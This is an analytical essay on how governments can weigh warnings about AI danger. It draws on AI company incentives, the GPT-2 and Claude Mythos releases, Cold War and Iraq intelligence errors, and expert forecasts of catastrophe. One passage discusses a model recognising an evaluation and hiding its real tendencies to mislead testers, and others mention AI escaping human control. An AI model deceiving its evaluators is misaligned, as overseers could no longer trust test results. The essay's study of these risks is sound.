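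The claim that a plot would serve the companies badly is the least certain of the three. The warnings have angered the White House and investors such as Baker, and they invite regulation. Yet Anthropic's value has risen to nearly a trillion dollars. Its revenue grew very quickly over the same period, which is enough to explain much of the rise, so the figures do not show whether the warnings helped or hurt. Even if a plot would serve the companies badly, they may attempt one because they expect it to work.

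The companies' defenders have most trouble explaining why people who say AI might kill everyone are still building it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says the natural reaction is to ask whether they belong to "some kind of death cult". He was criticising the view that careful companies should stay ahead so that they have time to make powerful AI safe before reckless ones build it. Someone who held that view and was sincerely afraid would keep building, but so would someone who was pretending to be afraid. Continuing to build is therefore little evidence of whether they mean what they say, though it is a reason to question their judgement.

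### People who profit from denying danger

Sacks's reassurances deserve the same skepticism as Anthropic's warnings. He is a venture capitalist and served in an administration that opposed state regulation of AI, so he had reasons to call the danger exaggerated even if it wasn't. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judges that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and calls the accusation convenient for some of their competitors. Anthropic's defenders can also have something to gain. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" while disclosing that his firm had invested in it.

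A source can also gain by denying a danger, as the tobacco industry did when it funded doubt about the harms of smoking, and a single AI company can have motives both to warn and to deny. According to a *New York Times* account reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees told OpenAI's executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

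OpenAI has often spoken in public about the risks of AI. A general warning about the future does not delay a product, but acting on a report of a fault in next month's release may delay that release. A government should therefore expect companies to give general warnings more readily than specific ones.

### GPT-2 and trust in later warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Some researchers considered this a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

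OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes withholding the full GPT-2 model as an experiment and says the company was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often remember OpenAI using. OpenAI also disclosed that it had chosen the sample texts by hand and that GPT-2 wrote reasonable ones only about half the time even on familiar subjects, so readers could make some allowance for selective reporting.

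OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

The staged release of GPT-2 probably does not explain the lack of misuse. Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* reports that more than five other groups had told OpenAI they had replicated the model, and that one published its own full-size version before OpenAI did. The simplest explanation is that a model of that quality was not very useful to criminals. The warning looks excessive for GPT-2, although the broader worry about machine-written deception was reasonable.

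A false warning from a company should reduce a government's trust in its next one. Suppose the government cannot tell whether the company is a careful source, which warns 30% of the time when there is no danger, or an eager one, which warns 85% of the time when there is no danger. Both warn 90% of the time when the danger is real. If the government considers the two equally likely, a warning raises the probability of danger from 2% to 3.1%. If a warning proves false, the probability that the company is an eager source rises from 50% to 74%, and a new warning then raises the probability of danger from 2% to only 2.5%.

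The company has lost about half of its power to persuade, but its warning is still some evidence of danger. False alarms therefore also make later warnings less persuasive, which is one reason why EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI in 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. But the calculation is too harsh on a source that expresses doubt, because someone who gives ten dangers a 10% chance each should expect about nine of them not to appear.

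The question came up again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2, and pointed out that Amodei and Clark had both signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement. Two months after the warning, Anthropic released the model more widely with added safeguards.

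That release is weak evidence of a publicity stunt, because a sincere company might have done the same. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported at the time of the original announcement that Anthropic planned to develop safeguards and then make models of this kind broadly available.

The evidence behind the two warnings also differed. OpenAI had sample texts and a prediction about how people might misuse GPT-2. Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A programmer can check a flaw like that without trusting Anthropic. The GPT-2 warning is a good reason to discount Anthropic's opinion of how dangerous its model was, but not to doubt that the flaw existed.

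## Inflated threats and missed threats in the history of intelligence

In 1959, nobody in Washington could check how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, so American intelligence agencies had to estimate the number from fragmentary evidence. Governments have made expensive decisions based on such estimates for decades, and historians can now use declassified records to check how accurate some of them were.

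Some intelligence errors were threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, knowingly or not. Others were missed threats. Historians mostly study famous failures, so these cases can show how errors arise but not how often warnings are wrong.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to reach the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

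The agencies then became less alarmed, but not by enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, compared the agencies' estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
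| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had tracked Soviet test flights and knew that the Soviet Union could build a working missile, but they wrongly assumed that its leaders would choose to build a large number. The missile's fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launcher needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. The Soviet Union stopped at four launchers for this missile, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, and waited for a smaller design.

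The agencies had some reason for doubt. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The agencies decided that the lack of firm evidence did not rule out missiles. This was partly reasonable, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only some of the country. But Roland Inlow, who led a team of missile analysts at the CIA, calculated that a force of about 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. An effort of that size should have left signs that analysts could detect without aerial photographs.

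Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he boasted that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev had good reason to make the same boast without any missiles, so the boast had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was very weak evidence that the claim was true.

Among the American armed services, the Air Force stood to gain most from a race in bombers and missiles, and it made the highest estimates of Soviet forces. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. In June 1961 they correctly put the current Soviet force at "a few". A government that ignored every interested party would have rejected its best estimate.

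Nobody in Washington had enough photographs of the likely launch areas to expose the error. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites. An American satellite returned the first usable pictures that August. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's long-range missile force barely existed.

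In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963; the true figure was 91. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union already had about 50. But the new evidence strongly supported the agencies' existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

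The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the US estimates of Soviet missiles "reasonable, although erroneous". That description is fair for the 1957 estimates but too generous for those of 1960, when the expected signs of construction were missing. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence estimated the long-range missiles more accurately, although they did worse on the shorter-range ones.

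### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics were accusing the agencies of the opposite mistake. President Gerald Ford's foreign intelligence advisers thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons, and in 1976 they arranged for three groups of outsiders to review the secret data. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, now known as Team B, studied Soviet aims. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had.

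One chapter concerns American nuclear missile submarines, which were safe as long as the Soviet Union could not find them. Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, but American agencies had not seen any such system in service. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

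The spending was evidence that Soviet leaders wanted such a system, but the failure to find one was not evidence that they had it. When surveillance is poor, finding nothing is only weak evidence of absence, but it cannot make the system more likely to exist, because a system that does not exist will never be found. The simpler explanation was that the research had not worked.

The best test would have been evidence about whether Soviet forces could follow American submarines at sea, and the US Navy was best placed to have it. Team B complained that the Navy tightly controlled much of the relevant evidence, and sensibly asked for a review by neutral scientists. It also accused the agencies of implying that the Soviet Union had no chance of success. But the estimate it quoted had allowed for a small chance, giving the Soviet Union "little potential" for success within ten years.

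Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had only 235 by then. The historian Richard Pipes, who led the team, maintained long afterwards that it had been right on the main question, because Soviet military doctrine did aim at winning a nuclear war. The political scientist Richard Betts thought Team B had confused how Soviet commanders would fight a nuclear war with whether Soviet leaders were willing to risk one.

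The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) approved of outside reviews but found that the choice of members had predetermined Team B's conclusions. The two technical groups did better because they and the agencies' analysts were willing to learn from each other. The committee recommended that future panels include people with a range of views.

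### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement, on the country's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They judged that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. According to an essay from FPRI, a foreign-policy research institute, the upper figure came from Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War of 1991, not from new information.

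The estimate was also the first to state definitely that Iraq had biological weapons. Much of the case came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and described germ-weapon factories built into lorries. American analysts relied on him but could not question him themselves. Satellite pictures showed a wall where he said the lorries drove in and out, and some analysts suggested that Iraq had put it there to deceive them. In autumn 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be inventing his story, though the agency's leaders later denied having heard the warning. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

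The nuclear case against Iraq relied heavily on aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed.

Inspections could have exposed these errors, and for the nuclear programme they largely did. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent inspectors back to Iraq in late 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and found no sign that the programme had restarted. This was strong evidence, because enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to move or hide. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to conceal. The United Nations inspectors looking for them had found no stockpiles but wanted several more months. The invasion began less than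 two weeks later. FPRI found that neither the American nor the British agencies had seriously reconsidered their main assumptions after the inspectors returned.

Three official inquiries examined what had gone wrong:

- The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the underlying reports did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. It blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.
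- Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain, also published that month, found that the government's public dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.
- The Silberman–Robb commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have them.

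### Why public debate did not correct the claims

Open debate is supposed to weed out weak arguments for war. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives five reasons why it did not do so over Iraq. The Bush administration shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraq's regional ambitions, which most experts had agreed it could, to whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would attack Americans at home.

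The administration also controlled the secret evidence. It released part of the October estimate before Congress voted on the war, but kept forty caveats and dissents from the public until July 2003. One was the State Department's view that the aluminium tubes were not for nuclear use.

The president's authority gave these claims an advantage over better-informed critics. In a poll in December 2002, Americans trusted the administration over international inspectors by 52% to 36%. The press, the opposition and independent experts did not counter this advantage. According to Kaufmann, more than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also left the public frightened and less sceptical.

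The inquiries showed that many of the errors came from the intelligence agencies. Kaufmann had argued otherwise before the inquiries reported. Publishing the whole October estimate would have given readers strong reasons to doubt the nuclear claims, but fewer reasons to doubt the chemical ones, on which the agencies broadly agreed. Publishing secret evidence helps most when somebody inside the government has already noticed the mistake.

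Benjamin Friedman argues in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the armed services and defence companies gain from alarm. An expensive defence programme benefits them greatly but costs each taxpayer very little, so they have a reason to gather information and argue their case, while taxpayers have little reason even to learn whether the danger is real. Organisations that form around a danger also keep warning of it after it has faded, because their budgets depend on it.

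Friedman thinks scholars blame too many bad decisions on misperception and too few on dishonesty. An official can mislead people without lying, by describing the worst case and leaving out how unlikely it is. Friedman compares this to warning a beginner on a gentle ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies.

According to his theory, rivalry can also limit exaggeration. When one service exaggerates a threat to win money, a rival that might lose that money has a reason to correct the claim. The Army and the Navy may have done this during the missile gap. But no comparably powerful organisation stood to lose from the claims about Iraq's weapons.

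### Honest error and deliberate exaggeration

People exaggerate deliberately when they claim more than they believe the evidence supports. Khrushchev's boast was a deliberate exaggeration, but the missile-gap estimates were mostly honest, since the analysts recorded their disagreements and cut their numbers sharply when better evidence arrived.

Before the Iraq war, most analysts sincerely believed that Iraq had kept some weapons. But when the CIA published its own version of the October estimate, it removed phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements between agencies. In Britain, according to FPRI, a member of the prime minister's communications staff suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee to make it more interesting to the media. Brian Jones, the chief specialist on such weapons in British defence intelligence, tried to moderate the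 government's claims and mostly failed, according to a Federation of American Scientists review of his book.

Pressure that falls short of an order is harder to classify. The Senate committee and the Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements. FPRI argues that officials asked the same questions so often that analysts understood which answers the officials wanted. Both accounts could be right. FPRI's best evidence is that the assessments became much more alarming in summer 2002 without a matching improvement in the information behind them.

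Better evidence can correct an honest error, but it is much less useful against deliberate exaggeration, because the person exaggerating may already have it. In that case, someone else needs access to the evidence.

### Attacks that came despite warnings

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had seen both armies gathering at the borders. But its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They therefore interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. They had grown more confident after a false alarm that spring, when Israel prepared for war even though its chief of military intelligence thought an attack unlikely. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that began in October.

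American agencies also had warnings before 11 September 2001. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that followers of Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be training at American flight schools. In August authorities in Minnesota detained a flight student whose behaviour had worried his instructors. The CIA had learned in 2000 that a suspected member of al-Qaeda had flown to Los Angeles, but he did not go on a watch list until late August 2001. Nobody put these facts together in time, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

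The third case is less clear. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq discovered that Western agencies had missed a large effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Many officials concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than anyone had thought. Kaufmann disagrees, because the inspectors found that Iraq was at least 18 months, and probably four to five years, from having enough uranium for one. It had completed only 8 of the 90 separators planned for its first electromagnetic plant, and they worked at about a fifth of the expected efficiency. The agencies had therefore missed a major part of the programme, but they may not have been far wrong about when it would succeed.

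The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained such failures in a 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She used "signals" for information that pointed to the attack and "noise" for information that was irrelevant or misleading. American officials had plenty of signals in 1941, but could not pick them out from the noise until after the attack, when they knew which ones had mattered.

Real warnings can be hard to pick out from false ones. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 20 concern a real plot, and its analysts flag 80% of those 20 and 5% of the rest. They will flag 16 real reports and 499 false leads, so about 97% of the flagged reports will be false. After an attack, an investigator will notice the 16 and wonder how anyone could have ignored them.

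Betts argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are unavoidable. Evidence is usually ambiguous, so analysts have to interpret it using what they already believe, and those beliefs are right most of the time. The obvious remedies also cause problems. If an agency always warns of the worst case, leaders spend too much or stop listening. If it assigns someone to object to every conclusion, colleagues learn to ignore that person. Betts thought governments should make modest improvements and also prepare to survive being surprised.

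The argument that nobody can prevent every intelligence failure is persuasive about Yom Kippur, where a sensible theory happened to be wrong. It is a poor excuse for trusting Curveball, because several people had specific reasons to doubt his story and available checks were skipped.

### How one correction led to the next mistake

After the missile gap, the agencies underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build in the later 1960s. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband, publicly accused them of making this error year after year. His criticism helped bring about Team B, which erred in the other direction.

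Something similar happened with Iraq. In September 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Congress that before the 1991 war the best estimates had put Iraq at least five to seven years from a nuclear weapon, and that the experts had been wrong. The surprise of 11 September gave analysts another reason not to dismiss alarming reports. The Butler inquiry found signs that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced the British assessments. If Kaufmann is right about 1991, officials were also correcting for a smaller error than they remembered.

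The mistake about Iraq made later warnings harder to believe. In early 2022 the United States correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but several European governments doubted the warning, partly because they remembered Iraq.

This doesn't prove that each error caused the next, since new evidence and new leaders also played a part. But an agency that responds to a missed threat only by believing alarming reports more readily has not improved its evidence. It will miss fewer threats and raise more false alarms, like the regulator who lowers the cut-off score on a test.

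### What the agencies changed, and whether it works

The American agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the Iraq inquiries. Analysts now have to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. They also have to state how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgement. "Likely", for example, means a probability of 55% to 80%. An analyst can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement, which means a single new report might change it.

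David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts with stated probabilities from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were very accurate overall but tended to be too cautious. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that using numbers made the analysts more accurate. But nobody could have checked the forecasts if the analysts had only written that things "might" happen.

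To avoid looking only for support for their favourite explanation, analysts can also list competing hypotheses in a table and mark which evidence contradicts each one. In an experiment that Mandel and colleagues reported in 2018, intelligence analysts who had learned this method judged probabilities slightly less accurately than analysts who had not. Correcting inconsistent probabilities and then averaging several analysts' judgements improved accuracy considerably. The experiment used only one artificial task, but it is a reason not to treat a completed table as proof of careful thinking.

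Organised dissent has a mixed record. Israel created a unit to challenge the prevailing view after the 1973 war, and the CIA formed its Red Cell for a similar purpose after the September 11 attacks. Psychologists have found that people who sincerely disagree stimulate better thinking than people told to play devil's advocate. Dissent also has to reach decision-makers in a form they can use. The American estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter concluded that it increased uncertainty instead of reducing it. The dissents in the Iraq estimate were much more useful, but the public did not see them in time.

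Checking sources has the most obvious value. Direct access to Curveball would have helped, and so would a clear warning on every report that nobody had confirmed his story. It is harder to show that such checks have prevented later errors, because agencies seldom publish the false reports they catch.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI models are much easier to examine than Soviet missiles were, because the CIA could not run repeated experiments on the Soviet missile programme. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, then change one detail and try again, and other teams with access can check the result.

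The comparison between intelligence and AI fits best on access to information. Companies choose what to disclose about their models, much as the White House chose which parts of the Iraq estimate to release. But a government can pass a law requiring companies to open their records, while the CIA had no way to compel the Soviet Union to do so. The 2003 inspections in Iraq show how quickly access can answer a question, and independent investigators inside AI companies could play a similar role.

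Many of the most serious warnings about AI concern future systems, so even with complete access, tests of today's models can inform these warnings but cannot confirm them. In this respect, the warnings are more like the 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles in 1963. Inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, were looking for weapons that either existed or did not.

Evaluation awareness can tempt people to repeat Team B's mistake. If a model behaves well in a test, someone may suggest that it recognised the test and hid its real tendencies. That possibility makes the result less reassuring, but good behaviour is evidence of deception only if a deceptive model is more likely than a harmless one to behave well in the test. That claim needs separate evidence, such as a record of the model reasoning about how to mislead its testers.

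Friedman's theory predicts different errors for different AI policies. Military contracts to counter a rival country's AI have concentrated benefits, so officials should watch for exaggerated threats. Safety rules for frontier models put large costs on a few companies and spread small benefits across the public, so the theory predicts that governments will respond too weakly. Safety organisations whose funding depends on concern about AI complicate this prediction, but they have far less money than the companies.

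Governments may also respond to a real event with the wrong remedy. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the attacks of 2001 strengthened a faction that already wanted to remove Saddam. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but they seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile states and terrorists threatened America. Similarly, a terrible case of a person misusing AI might empower people who mainly fear AI systems escaping human control, and they might then introduce measures that would not have prevented the misuse. The post warns that such a faction might also carry out its policies badly. A reader's comment recommends preparing clear plans before a shock comes.

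This is one historical case, and its author does not claim expertise in it. The post also plays down public demand for the war. Kaufmann reports that 74% of Americans supported invading Iraq in November 2001, long before the main campaign for it. The shock gave the administration an opportunity, but support had already fallen to about 50% by August 2002, before rising to 66% as officials made their case.

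A shock can also help people who want fewer rules. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was unusually cheap to train. One reader of the post suggests that the release helped opponents of American chip export restrictions by making the restrictions look useless, even though it was arguably a reason to tighten them.

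## Expert forecasts of catastrophe as evidence

Much of the evidence about catastrophe from future AI systems consists of experts' estimates of its probability, because nobody can inspect a system that does not exist yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates ranging from under 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and they do not all define the catastrophe in the same way. Estimates also come from surveys, which put one question to many researchers, from forecasting tournaments, which add debate and rewards, and from structured arguments, which break the catastrophe into steps.

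### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a project that since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the answers from 2024. Alexander reports that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the same survey, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

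According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent sees one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The broadest version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this outcome. The second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third covers only cases where the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the broadest version of the question got a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The version about losing control got a median of 10%, which is inconsistent with the 5% median because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain part of the gap, but few respondents can have calculated their answers carefully. AI Impacts also acknowledges that "disempowerment"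 covers disasters that people survive, and that respondents may have given literal extinction only a small part of the probability.

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. In its 2024 survey, 1,580 people responded and tens of thousands did not, which suggests a response rate below 10%. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried researchers are. In an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

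In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond. If half of the respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, only a quarter of all researchers would. The survey would then double the true share, a large error, but a large minority of researchers would still be worried.

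AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. In its 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group. This makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but it also suggests that careful study had little influence on the 5% figure.

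The format of the question may matter even more. In one experiment that AI Impacts discusses, people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then estimated the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than usual. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that respondents who have thought hard about the question do not give lower figures.

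*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a correction to media hype. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, also reports that the response rate was only 4%.

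Other surveys ask people what they would tolerate or what should be done. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would accept in pursuit of global AI leadership. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Answers like these combine an estimate of the danger with a threshold for acting on it. Someone who estimates 1% and tolerates 0.5% gives the same answer as someone who estimates 50% and tolerates 10%, so a government cannot infer a probability from either survey.

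### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

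Their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 remained far apart:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If each side had known facts that the other lacked, months of debate should have brought them closer. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that had little to do with AI, so more debate over the same evidence would probably not have helped.

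Rewarding accuracy also works poorly for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This can encourage careful thought if participants expect the others to be careful too, but it can also encourage them to copy a well-known estimate.

### Forecasts built from explicit steps

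A structured argument makes the reasons for an estimate easier to see. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build AI able to overpower humanity, a 40% chance that such a system would try, and a 20% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives a 4% chance that all of this happens. A critic can accept the first two figures and dispute the third.

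However, moderate disagreements about each step compound into a large disagreement about the result. Estimates of 70%, 60% and 40% multiply to 17%, while estimates of 30%, 20% and 10% multiply to 0.6%. Neither set looks absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of 28.

Forecasters also use explicit models to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, an acceleration they called "very unexpected". They all now think that in 2027 AI will probably be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI systems. Previously, the highest chance any of them gave to this happening before 2029 was 50%.

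Readers can trace that revision to METR's estimate and dispute it. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. But predicting when powerful AI will arrive does little to show whether people could control it, and experts disagree most about that step in arguments like the one above.

### How the short-term predictions turned out

The tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI systems scored much higher than expected on three standard tests, and in July 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3%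 and 8.6%.

These results are some reason to trust the experts more about AI. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the strength of the evidence, because rapid general progress produced all four outcomes, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

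Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. The experts' better record on the speed of AI progress therefore does not show that their 3% estimate is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

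Newer forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 about the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all gave medians of 3 to 4 hours. AI had already reached 3 hours in April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By then the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts, with AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028 instead of 2030.

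The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median respondent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. An expert panel's forecasts in 2025 were closer. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

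Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities and almost everyone else too pessimistic. The comparison covers only 18 months and the forecasts Todd chose to check, including some of Todd's own. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Experts have been better at predicting AI's effects on the economy than its abilities, and a forecast of catastrophe requires predicting both.

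### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. A forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

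Forecasters can use theory in place of past cases to estimate the probability of some events that no one has observed. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. No comparable theory connects AI progress, or government responses to it, with the probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make up for a forecaster's lack of data or a theory, because ordinary questions hardly test skill at predicting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

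That number is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. If both answered the same thousand or so questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster would usually score higher. So skill at forecasting rare events can be measured in principle. But hardly anyone has answered that many suitable questions, and skill at predicting rare wars or epidemics might not carry over to AI.

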